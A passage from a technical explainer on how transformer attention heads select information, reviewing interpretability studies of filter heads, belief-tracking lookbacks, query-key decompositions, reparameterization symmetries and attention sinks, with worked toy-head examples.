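If the model has already read the question when it reaches an item, it can immediately check whether the item fits the question and store the result in the vector at that position. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested for such a match flag by replacing the vectors at each item with vectors for the same word taken from unrelated text, which removes any stored result. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent when the question came first, but stayed at 96 per cent when it came last.

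The researchers then flagged the wrong item as a match. They replaced its vectors with ones from a prompt whose question it satisfied, and replaced every other item's vectors with ones from prompts whose questions that item failed. When the question came first, the model tended to choose the flagged item, even though it fitted neither of the two questions used in the patching experiment. The flag had little influence when the question came last.

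The flag differs from a usual advertisement, which describes a source in advance for any request that might come. The source still computes its key from its own vector alone, but that vector now contains the result of comparing the item with the question. The final query only has to match the flag, so most of the selection happens before the final head compares queries with keys.

The two mechanisms can operate together. In Llama-70B, queries taken from question-first prompts still had a causality of 0.398 when moved to question-last prompts, so the model had represented the request even though it relied mainly on flags.

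### Pointers in stories about belief

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found a longer chain of matches. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

They propose that the model answers using what they call lookbacks. The model copies one piece of information, the reference, to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier word together with a payload. The other, the pointer, is stored at a later position where the model will need that payload. The pointer contributes to a query and the address to a key, and the two match because they derive from the same reference, like the two halves of a cloakroom ticket. The OV circuit then copies the payload to the later position. Unlike the query for a fruit, a pointer doesn't describe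 what it retrieves.

In these stories, the references record whether a character or a drink, for example, was mentioned first or second. The model uses two lookbacks, one after the other.

| Lookback | Pointer at the final token | Address at the drink | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | The character and object in the question | The character and object that go with this drink | Whether this drink came first or second |
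| Answer | Whether the required drink came first or second | Whether this drink came first or second | The drink itself, such as "beer" |

The binding lookback delivers a piece of information as its payload, and the answer lookback uses that same information as its pointer to search. "Payload" and "pointer" therefore describe how information is used at a particular step, and a head can deliver a value that a later head will use only to form a query.

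Prakash and colleagues tested this account mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories in each experiment. In one experiment, the second story of each pair introduced the characters and objects in the opposite order and had different drinks, so the correct answer was, for example, "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. They ran the model on the first story but replaced the final token's residual stream vector with the one from the second story, one layer at a time.

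When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", the other drink in the first story. "Beer" is the wrong answer for the first story and doesn't appear in the second, so the patched vector must have specified which drink to retrieve, and the model then retrieved it from the story it was processing. The lookback therefore passes the transfer test, at least between stories built from the same template.

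In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues tested a prediction that is harder to explain in other ways. If the pointer and address are copies of one reference, changing the reference before the model copies it should change both, so they should still match and the answer should stay the same. If the address is held fixed, however, the changed pointer should lead to the wrong drink. When they changed the references at the characters and objects, the answer mostly stayed the same. When they also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, the model switched to the other drink, and the effect was strongest between layers 20 and 34.

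They found a similar pattern in stories that also state whether one character can see the other. Replacing the vectors at that statement changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced, as we would expect if the pointer and address were by then in separate places and had to match. The payload of this third lookback is still uncertain.

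These experiments replaced vectors in the residual stream, not the queries, keys and values of particular heads. This matters little at the final token, because no later position attends to it. It matters more at the drink tokens, where the same vector supplies both keys and values, so the researchers changed the address and payload of the binding lookback together. They found heads in the later layers whose query matrices align with the pointer's directions, and others whose value matrices align with the payload's, but this alignment is only correlational evidence. The roles are therefore well supported for the network as a whole, but less so for any single head.

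The stories were also simple, and each experiment used only stories that the model answered correctly. Many models could not do the task. The 8-billion-parameter version of the same Llama model, for example, answered only 35 per cent of the basic stories correctly. Prakash and colleagues obtained further results from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They also found preliminary signs of the same mechanism, in similar layers, when they used an existing set of belief stories.

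### Which parts of a query and key match?

Patching a whole query moves everything the query contains. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the particular directions in which queries and keys match.

The researchers first trained a single attention head on an artificial task that requires an address and a payload. Each of 16 source vectors encodes two hidden variables and one of ten labels, which is the payload. A separate selector vector encodes the same two variables as one of the sources, but in a different way and without the label. The head had to find the matching source and output its label, which it did with 99 per cent accuracy in most versions of the task.

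To find how the head represents one of the variables, they paired each query $q$ with two keys. The first, $k_+$, matches the query on that variable and the second, $k_-$, doesn't, while both have the same value for the other variable. The contrastive covariance is

$$\Delta C = E[q k_+^T] - E[q k_-^T]$$

where $E$ is an average over many examples. Each term is a table of average products between the numbers in the query and the numbers in the key. Subtracting one from the other removes what the two cases have in common and leaves the part due to the match. A standard method, singular value decomposition, then splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and gives the strength of each pair. The number of strong pairs is an estimate of how many dimensions the variable takes up.

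The method found the correct number of dimensions when the head had enough room for both variables. When the head had too few dimensions, it represented the variables in overlapping directions and the method no longer separated them. In one of the heads with enough room, Lee and colleagues exchanged only the relevant parts of two keys. All the attention moved from the correct source to the other one. The same exchange in random directions had a much smaller effect.

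They then applied the method to filter heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. In the Llama model, each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, had a $\Delta C$ of rank one, with a single direction for queries and a single direction for keys. This is less surprising than it seems. Every query used for the fruit calculation asks for a fruit. If those queries vary independently of the keys, then

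$$\Delta C = E[q]\,(E[k_+] - E[k_-])^T$$

which has rank one however the head represents fruit.

Changing the keys gave stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues took the keys of two items, such as a fruit and an animal, and swapped their components along the five category directions. Much of the attention moved to the other item, far more than when they swapped components along five random directions. Some stayed on the original item, so the heads must also have matched on features the method had not found.

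They found something similar in prompts that asked which box contained a certain object. Swapping the directions for the object's order of mention moved some of the attention, and so did swapping the directions for its identity. Swapping both moved most of it. In a worked example, the two features together did not fully explain the attention scores. The features also added somewhat to the scores of wrong boxes, which a plot of the final attention weights might not show.

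This study supports the claim that the key side can be changed separately, and its random controls provide good evidence that the effect is specific. In the language models, however, it measured the effect on attention but not on the answer, so it doesn't show what the heads delivered. The researchers also chose the filter heads by their attention, which Sen Sharma and colleagues had found to be a weaker criterion. Because a researcher must choose a feature in advance, the method can confirm that a category matters but can't reveal what else a head matches.

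### Signals from earlier parts of the network

Other researchers start with a large attention weight and trace its causes. *Talking Heads* (2024), by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, reported that layers in GPT-2 write to small subspaces of the residual stream that later layers read. One three-dimensional subspace indexes the items in a list. When a list has many items, they crowd this space and the model has trouble copying the right one. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also found low-dimensional signals between heads in GPT-2 and showed that they affect both attention and the model's answers.

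Franco and Crovella (2025) turned this idea into a general method in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. They define attention-causal communication as low-dimensional features that the model writes to and reads from tokens, and that provably cause attention patterns. In a poster on the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they state the problem as finding the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components responsible for a head attending from one token to another. If those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended to that token.

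The search applies singular value decomposition to the QK matrix, which gives pairs of directions, $u_n$ for the destination and $v_n$ for the source, each pair with a strength $\sigma_n$. The attention score is then a sum:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_n \sigma_n (u_n \cdot x_i)(v_n \cdot x_j)$$

Since $x_i$ and $x_j$ are sums of earlier components' outputs, we can divide the score further, into contributions from one component along one direction.

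In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) call each of these contributions a candidate signal. Their revised method removes the most important candidates, from either the destination or the sources, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The 2025 method used a linear substitute for softmax, which they say introduced spurious components. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, the new method reduced the average number of connections in a traced circuit from 639 to 154.

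Another test checked whether the signals have recognisable meanings. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, based on texts where the signal was strong. A language model then judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63 per cent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The standard is lenient, since a description only has to do better than chance. Most of the signals in Gemma still failed, either because the descriptions were poor or because the signals don't correspond to anything easy to describe.

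One head in GPT-2 attends to the name that should come next, which is "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". A plausible label for its query, such as "requests the recipient", can be wrong because Franco and colleagues found that the signals behind this attention depend on the order of the names. If the recipient comes second in the opening pair, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", an important signal is "second item in a parallel pair". If the recipient comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

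Franco and colleagues also found that in mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components but often different signals. This could be consistent with the filter-head queries that transferred between languages, despite the apparent conflict. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a transferred query only has to match the new keys well enough to select the right item. Two queries could do that and still contain different signals.

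The method removes signals from the destination and the sources separately, so it changes each side on its own. But it selects signals because removing them lowers the attention weight, so the fall in attention isn't independent evidence. Better evidence is that removing some of the signals often affected performance on the name task, although it barely changed the residual stream. The method doesn't test values, and the "communication" is between components of the network, not between positions as in Karpathy's account.

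### How much the tests establish

The table compares the four lines of work, leaving out the artificial task.

| Study | Separate change | Transfer | Specificity | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Passed for queries and keys | Passed for several kinds of meaning when the question comes last | Passed | Partial, since the answer follows the attended position |
| Prakash and colleagues | Passed in the residual stream, not within single heads | Passed between similar stories | Partial, from effects in particular layers | Partial, since the drink appears after retrieval |
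| Lee and colleagues | Passed for keys | Not tested with whole queries | Passed | Not tested |
| Franco and colleagues | Partial, because the method selects for it | Not tested | Partial | Not tested |

The evidence for requests and addresses is good, but the evidence for payloads is weaker because none of these studies changed only the values at a source and then checked the answer. The key swap comes closest, but it doesn't show whether the heads delivered a word or its position in the list.

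The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Most of them require the model to find an answer that is already a word in the prompt, and a lookup would be useful for that kind of problem. Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried two tasks that need more than finding one item. When they disabled the heads identified for counting, the model still got 90 per cent of the counts right, and for checking whether the list contained a certain kind of item the figure was 99 per cent. The model evidently has other ways to do these tasks.

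The researchers selected the filter heads for their effects, but they did so using object categories and English prompts, so the heads' success with professions and other languages was not built into the selection. We can infer little from this about the other 98 per cent of heads. Patching the queries of 79 random heads never transferred the request, so whatever those queries represent was not enough to make the model pick out a fruit.

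## Does a query have a meaning apart from the keys?

The filter-head experiments moved queries between texts but did not change the head's matrices. We can also change the matrices so that a query contains almost any numbers and the head still computes exactly the same scores. The request a query represents therefore depends on the keys it is compared with.

### The same head with different queries

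Take any invertible matrix $M$, that is, any matrix whose effect another matrix, $M^{-1}$, can undo. Multiply every query by $M^T$ and every key by $M^{-1}$. The dot product becomes

$$(M^T q) \cdot (M^{-1} k) = q^T M M^{-1} k = q \cdot k$$

so every score stays the same, and so do the attention weights and the output. To build the change into a model, we replace $W_Q$ with $M^T W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-1} W_K$.

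For the toy head, we can use

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $M^T$ turns a query $(a, b)$ into $(a, a+b)$, and $M^{-1}$ turns a key $(a, b)$ into $(a-b, b)$.

| | Original | Rewritten | Score in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | |
| Key of token 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Key of token 2 | (0, 1) | (-1, 1) | 0 |
| Key of token 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

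The original query looked like a request for the first coordinate because it pointed along token 1's key. The rewritten query is at 45 degrees to that key. If the top right entry of $M$ were 100 instead of 1, the query would be (2, 200), almost at a right angle to token 1's key, but the score would still be 2.

For a head with 64-dimensional queries, $M$ is a 64-by-64 matrix, so 4,096 numbers can be chosen freely. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, that is a sixteenth of the numbers in the head's query and key matrices combined.

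*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem about how far this freedom extends. Suppose two attention layers give the same output for every input. Apart from exceptional settings of the weights, they must have the same number of heads, and we can pair the heads so that the two in each pair differ only by a matrix $M$ on the query-key side and a similar matrix on the value-output side. Rotary position embedding narrows the choice of $M$ to a scaling and a rotation within each pair of dimensions.

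The choice of $M$ can mislead researchers who measure queries or keys separately. Some methods shrink a model by ranking its heads by gradient size and removing the lowest-ranked ones. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested such rankings with the simplest $M$, which multiplies a head's queries by a constant and divides its keys by the same constant. This changed the rankings but not the models' predictions. In 66 comparisons on language classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after was only one in three. In the most extreme pruning test, Kim removed 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, and the rankings disagreed on four of the 22. One pruned model was 94.84 per cent accurate and the other 50.92 per cent, about as good as guessing.

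### What stays the same

The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ doesn't depend on $M$. If the destination's residual stream vector contains a direction $a$ and the source's contains a direction $b$, the pair contributes $a^T W_{QK}\, b$ to the score however we write the queries and keys. A statement such as "when the destination contains $a$, sources containing $b$ score higher" therefore describes the head itself, while the direction of the query alone also depends on the choice of $M$.

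We can make a query readable by itself if we first multiply it by the key matrix:

$$p_i = W_K^T q_i, \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = p_i \cdot x_j$$

The vector $p_i$ has the same dimension as the residual stream and is the same for every $M$. In *Reframing Attention*, McCormick calls it a pattern and compares it directly with token vectors. For the word "happy", the pattern from one first-layer head of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, was closest to "make", "making", "made" and "makes". This head plausibly attends from "happy" to a nearby "make", but the comparison doesn't show that it does so in real sentences.

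We obtained this pattern, which looks like a request with a meaning of its own, by moving the key matrix to the query side. We could equally move the query matrix to the key side and compare $W_Q^T k_j$ with the destination's unprocessed vector $x_i$. The scores would be the same, so the formula doesn't determine how much of the match belongs to the request and how much to the advertisement. McCormick notes that the language model DeepSeek-V2 uses this freedom to save memory. It stores a compressed vector for each token, and the matrix that would expand this vector into a key can be merged with the query matrix.

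Some of the experiments in the previous section depend on $M$ more than others. Lee and colleagues looked for matching directions in the contrastive covariance $\Delta C$, an average over products of queries and keys. Rewriting the head changes $\Delta C$ to $M^T \Delta C\, (M^T)^{-1}$. The rank stays the same, and so does the trace (the sum of the diagonal), which is the average difference in dot product between matching and non-matching keys. But the singular values and the angles between directions generally change. The strength of each pair of directions, and exactly what a swap of key components transfers, therefore depend partly on which of the equivalent versions of the head training happened to produce. The signals that Franco and colleagues traced don't depend on $M$ because they come from the product matrix itself.

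### Which side is asking?

The dot product of two vectors is the same in either order, so a score doesn't show which vector is the request and which is the advertisement. We can see where the difference comes from by giving the toy head a second destination, with the query (0, 2).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination A, query (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Destination B, query (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

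Attention applies softmax along each row, so destination A's weights over the three tokens sum to 1, and token 1 gets 0.787. If we applied softmax down each column instead, token 1's weights over the two destinations would sum to 1, with 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B. If the values also went from the destinations to the tokens, the tokens would receive the information, and we would call their vectors queries.

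Some models use one table of scores in both directions. *NeuFA* (2022) describes a system for aligning speech with its transcript that has two sets of keys and values and no separate queries. The system applies softmax to the shared table and to its transpose to get the weights for each direction. *Perceiving Longer Sequences With Bi-Directional Cross-Attention Transformers* (2024) describes a similar arrangement between input tokens and a separate set of latent vectors. Each vector serves as both query and key, so the projections need a third fewer parameters than those of two ordinary attention steps.

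In a model that generates text from left to right, the causal mask also assigns the roles of query and key. Of any two positions, only the later one can attend to the other, so it supplies the query regardless of what the two vectors contain.

A head can still learn to treat the roles differently. The matrix $W_{QK}$ need not be symmetric, so the score with "Aunt" as destination and "Sally" as source can differ from the score when the two are swapped. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) traces the degree of asymmetry to how the model was trained. $W_{QK}$ was highly symmetric in models trained to use context on both sides of a word and strongly directional in models trained to predict the next token. The study found this pattern in text, audio and image models.

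SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, examines what a head loses if it uses one matrix for both queries and keys. With $W_Q = W_K$, every pair of tokens has the same score in both directions, and a token's score with itself cannot be negative. SS avoids these restrictions by arranging the heads in a ring. Each head has one matrix, whose output is that head's query and the previous head's key, so the same vector is a request in one head and an advertisement in another.

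This halves the number of query-key parameters. In small experiments on text, images and associative recall (finding the value that went with a given key earlier in a sequence), SS found performance stayed competitive with the usual design. The ring learned associative recall more slowly, with accuracy jumping after an average of 2,171 training steps instead of 1,632. The tests are too small to show that large models could work without separate matrices, but a vector evidently doesn't have to specialise as a request or an advertisement to work as either.

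### Preferences that no query requested

Even within a fixed head, part of a high score may have nothing to do with the particular query. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates this part by comparing each vector with an average. Leaving position aside for the moment, let $\bar{q}$ and $\bar{k}$ be the head's average query and key over many texts, and let $\tilde{q}_i$ and $\tilde{k}_j$ be the differences between these averages and the query and key in the current text. The dot product then has four terms:

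$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar{q} \cdot \bar{k} + \tilde{q}_i \cdot \bar{k} + \bar{q} \cdot \tilde{k}_j + \tilde{q}_i \cdot \tilde{k}_j$$

The two terms that contain the mean key $\bar{k}$ are the same for every source $j$, so they do not affect the attention weights. Adding a constant $c$ to every score in a row multiplies each exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) lists this as a further freedom alongside the choice of $M$.

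A key therefore has no natural zero. Token 3's key in the toy head is (0, 0), but this doesn't mean the token advertises nothing. Adding (5, 5) to all three keys would raise every score by 10 and leave the weights unchanged. Adding the same vector to every query generally does change the weights, because it raises some sources' scores more than others.

Suppose that the toy head's average query is (1.5, 0) and its average key is (1/3, 1/3). The scores then divide as follows.

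| Term | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean query, mean key | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Specific query, mean key | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Mean query, specific key | 1.000 | -0.500 | -0.500 |
| Specific query, specific key | 0.333 | -0.167 | -0.167 |
| Total score | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Token 1 scores 2 points higher than the other tokens. The mean query accounts for 1.5 points of this lead, and this query's deviation from the mean accounts for only 0.5. A destination with an average query would therefore also give token 1 the highest score. The term that combines the mean query with the specific key raises the head's scores for certain sources, and its contribution is the same for every query.

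Each term is a dot product between part of a query and part of a key, so the split is the same for every $M$. But it depends on which texts we average over, so a head's standing preference may differ between computer code and fiction.

The paper computes a separate mean query and mean key for each position in the text. The term with both means therefore doesn't cancel, and it shows whether a head attends evenly across the text or mostly to the last few tokens. The term with the specific query and the mean key usually varied little between positions, so it mostly canceled in softmax. These results come from a preliminary analysis of a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

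### Several matches in one query

Kamath and colleagues' division of the score into pairs of features, which they call QK attributions, goes much further. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each residual stream vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. At position $i$, this gives

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + e_i$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is its strength at that position, $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is the remaining error. Substituting this sum for both vectors in the score and multiplying out gives

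$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b'} f_a(i)\, f_{b'}(j)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_{b'} + \text{terms with the bias or error}$$

The researchers rank the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones. The choice of $M$ doesn't affect the result because the calculation uses only residual stream directions and the product matrix.

To decide which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a link between two features. This contribution is the product of the attention weight, the strengths of the two features, and the degree to which the OV circuit turns one into the other.

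In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, both the heads that copied the name and the earlier heads, which mark "Sally" as following "Aunt", matched on content. In the earlier heads, query-side features for a first name at "Sally" matched key-side features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." In the simplest account of induction, these heads just attend to the previous token. The researchers left open how much position contributed.

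To stop the copying by changing the keys, the researchers had to weaken the aunt-or-uncle feature in many heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to weaken the feature in fewer than half as many. Changing only the query side also changed Claude's answer to another prompt, a request in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Claude normally answers "grand" (big), but when the researchers weakened features for "opposite" on the query side, it predicted "petit" and words of similar meaning.

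The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt shows most clearly that a query can contain several requests at once. It had two strong matches, one for the token after "Mary" and one for the name of an aunt or uncle, with only small cross terms between them. If all these features acted along a single direction, each interaction would be the product of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature:

$$g_{ab} = u_a w_b$$

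The product of the two cross terms would then equal the product of the two matching terms, since

$$g_{12}\, g_{21} = u_1 w_2\, u_2 w_1 = g_{11}\, g_{22}$$

If the table of interactions had a rank of 1, two large matching terms would mean that the cross terms could not both be small. The table must therefore have a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture of the prompt a "dramatic oversimplification".

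Lee and colleagues saw a similar separation in their artificial task, where a head with enough dimensions matched each coordinate of a hidden variable independently. A label such as "the request for the right source" would hide these separate matches. In heads too small to keep the variables apart, the request might not divide cleanly into parts at all.

The bias terms correspond to the standing preferences described above. The general bias towards names in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt is one of these, because it comes from the constant part of the query, which doesn't depend on what the destination contains.

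The question about the end of the Second World War is a more surprising example. Claude had marked the tokens of the answer "1945" with a feature for a correct answer, and the heads that selected option B matched this feature partly through the query's constant term. Kamath and colleagues conclude that these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

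One experiment changed the correct-answer feature only in the keys. Weakening it at option B and adding it at option A or C changed Claude's answer. In communicative terms, this head might be described as the final token asking which option is correct. The experiment supports half of that description, because the keys do mark the correct option. But part of the "question" is present even when no question has been asked.

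### Query parts and key parts

Another approach is to look for the pairs in the model's weights instead of its activity. The hard part is finding parts of the query and key that belong together. An early attempt in 2024 trained a dictionary for queries and another for keys together, and judged them by how well they reproduced GPT-2 Small's attention pattern. It then removed the pairings between the two dictionaries that made no difference to the pattern.

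Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weight matrices themselves. Their method writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training favours parts that the model needs on few tokens and can do without on the rest, even when an adversary chooses which unneeded parts to remove. Applied to $W_Q$ and $W_K$, this gives

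$$W_{QK} = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\, (U_{Q,c} \cdot U_{K,c'})\, V_{K,c'}^T$$

The vector $V_{Q,c}$ is the direction that query part $c$ reads at the destination, and $V_{K,c'}$ is the direction that key part $c'$ reads at the source. The dot product of the two $U$ vectors in the middle determines how strongly the parts interact. Rewriting the head with $M$ changes both of these vectors but not their dot product.

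Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One query part in the second layer responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "becomes". It is strongly active on most of these verbs, including in "she is" and "they are", but in those phrases it usually has no effect on the model's output. It matters mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. The researchers traced this to two key parts that interact strongly with the query part, one active on "it" and the other mostly on "there". Without a matching key, the query part is active but barely affects where the head attends.

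The example shows how a query can be mislabeled. If we looked only at where the query part is active, we would call it a detector of linking verbs, but we need the key parts to see what it selects. The match is also cruder than the phrase "asks whether this is an 'it is' construction" suggests, because a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Another query part in the same layer is needed on 96.7 per cent of tokens, so it can hardly express a request specific to one destination token. One key part it pairs with is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words, and together they direct attention to the boundaries of sentences and phrases. This is again a standing preference, in which only the key side varies much with the text.

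The interaction between linking verbs and "it" is strongest in one head but also present in another, and the attention to boundaries involves nearly every head in the layer. So a single match can involve the queries of several heads, and a query can also combine several matches. However, the model is small, and the researchers describe only a few of its many pairs.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) reach a related view from philosophy in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*. They interpret each coordinate of a query as a property and treat the keys as parameters of a transformation applied to the query, so the keys' interpretation is relative to that of the query. Each key provides a "token-indexed point of view", and the scores are different values of one property characteristic of the head. This property comes from combining the properties assigned to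 the keys, so on their account a score isn't about the query's properties alone.

Their framework describes how such interpretations could fit together, but they explicitly leave open what would make a vector represent one thing rather than another. The freedom to choose $M$ makes that question harder for an interpretation based on coordinates. In the rewritten toy head, the second coordinate of a query is the sum of the original two. If each original coordinate stood for a property, the new one would stand for a mixture of both, even though the head behaves exactly as before.

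### Why a saved query works in a new text

The transfer experiments seem to count against the view that a query has no meaning apart from the keys. The query for "fruit" that Sen Sharma and colleagues saved also selected the fruit in new lists, even in other languages. If the query's meaning depended entirely on the keys of its original text, the transfer should have failed.

In their procedure, though, each saved query goes back into the head it came from. The text and its keys change, but $W_K$ does not. The head encodes the new fruit's key in the same way as the old one's, so the saved query matches it. The experiments therefore show that a filter head's encoding is consistent across texts, which the formulas don't guarantee. They don't establish that the query would mean "fruit" in any other head.

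The toy head shows what could happen if the code changed. If the top right entry of $M$ is set to -2, the head's own query becomes (2, -4) and token 2's key becomes (2, 1), but the scores remain 2, 0 and 0. If the original query, (2, 0), is then inserted into this rewritten head, the scores become 2, 4 and 0, and token 2 receives 87 per cent of the attention. The same query selects token 1 in one version of the head and token 2 in the other, although the two versions behave identically when each uses its own queries.

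Heads share a code only if something forces them to. In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use to save memory, several heads have their own queries but use the same keys. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that the same matrix $M$ must then apply to every head in the group, because changing the shared keys for one head changes them for all. A query moved between two heads in such a group would therefore be compared with keys that use the same code, though the heads may use different parts of it. Heads with separate keys have no such constraint, so a query for "fruit" in one head could select something else in another.

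## What does a head return when nothing matches, or when many tokens do?

A database search can return no records, but an attention head always assigns weight to the available sources. Softmax makes the weights for each destination sum to one, so the total is the same however well or badly the keys match.

### Dividing a fixed total

In the toy head, the query is (2, 0). Token 1 has the key (1, 0) and scores 2, while tokens 2 and 3 score 0. Each row below makes one change to this setup.

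| Change | Token 1's score | Token 1's weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.787 | (0.787, 0.107) |
| Add a fourth token with key (1, 0) and value (0, 1) | 2 | 0.440 | (0.440, 0.500) |
| Set the query to (0, 0) | 0 | 0.333 | (0.333, 0.333) |
| Replace tokens 2 and 3 with 999 tokens that score 0 | 2 | 0.007 | almost entirely the average of the 999 values |

Adding the fourth token doesn't alter the query or token 1's key, yet token 1 loses more than two fifths of its weight. The output is a blend of two matching values, and the destination receives neither of them alone. Only the ratio between two weights is independent of the other tokens:

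$$A_{ij} / A_{im} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{im})$$

Token 1 always gets 7.389 times as much weight as a token that scores 2 points less. Its share of the total weight depends on the other tokens' scores.

A query of zeros is the nearest thing to making no request, but the head still returns the plain average of the values.

The last row shows how many poor matches can outweigh one good one. To get a weight of $w$ against $n$ tokens that score 0, a token needs a score of

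$$s = \ln n + \ln \frac{w}{1-w}$$

For a weight of 0.9, that is about 9.1 against 999 tokens and about 16 against a million.

### Attention sinks

Many heads are useful only occasionally, so a model needs a way to make them return almost nothing the rest of the time. Trained models often do this by giving most of the attention weight to a token with a small value vector, usually the first token in the text. Such a token is called an attention sink.

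Suppose we add a token to the start of the toy text. It scores 5 with every query (a standing preference of the kind described in the previous section), and its value is (0, 0).

| Query | Sink's weight | Token 1's weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.980 | 0.007 | (0.007, 0.007) |
| (2, 0) | 0.941 | 0.047 | (0.047, 0.006) |
| (8, 0) | 0.047 | 0.952 | (0.952, 0.000) |

The sink sets a threshold. The head returns very little until some token scores well above 5, and then it returns that token's value almost unchanged.

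Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to handle very long streams of text without storing the keys and values of every earlier token. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity on a book was 5,158, but keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

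Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to losing a large part of softmax's denominator. The toy head behaves the same way. If we delete the sink while the query is (0, 0), the weight of each remaining token jumps from 0.007 to 0.333, and the head goes from returning almost nothing to returning a full-sized average.

They suggest that the first tokens take this role because every later token can attend to them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter vectors than those of other tokens. A short key would normally produce small scores, but this one points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it still scores higher than the other keys.

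### Large weights on small values

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution, $A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, instead of the weight alone, to take the size of the values into account. The paper applied this measure to BERT, which often gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages. Across nearly 35 million cases, the marker's weight and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of -0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was -0.06.

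BERT also reduced the contribution of common words through their values. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency. A head can therefore reduce a token's contribution without lowering its attention weight. However, length is an imperfect measure of influence, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel.

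*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that works much like the toy head with a sink. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text. Of the tokens plotted in the paper, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start marker had the shortest.

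They also measured how common sinks are in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The first token received an average weight of at least 0.8 from 46 per cent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 per cent in the 70-billion one and 78 per cent in the 405-billion one. On the prompts they used, most heads in the two larger models were largely inactive.

### Why models learn sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop a deep network from mixing its positions together too much. Each attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and after enough layers the vectors could become hard to tell apart. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the network if they had removed the start marker. In small models they trained on texts of different lengths, sinks hardly appeared with texts of 128 tokens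 and became common with longer ones, as their explanation predicts. However, in a small model trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sink but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so some of the effects of removal may come from general disruption.

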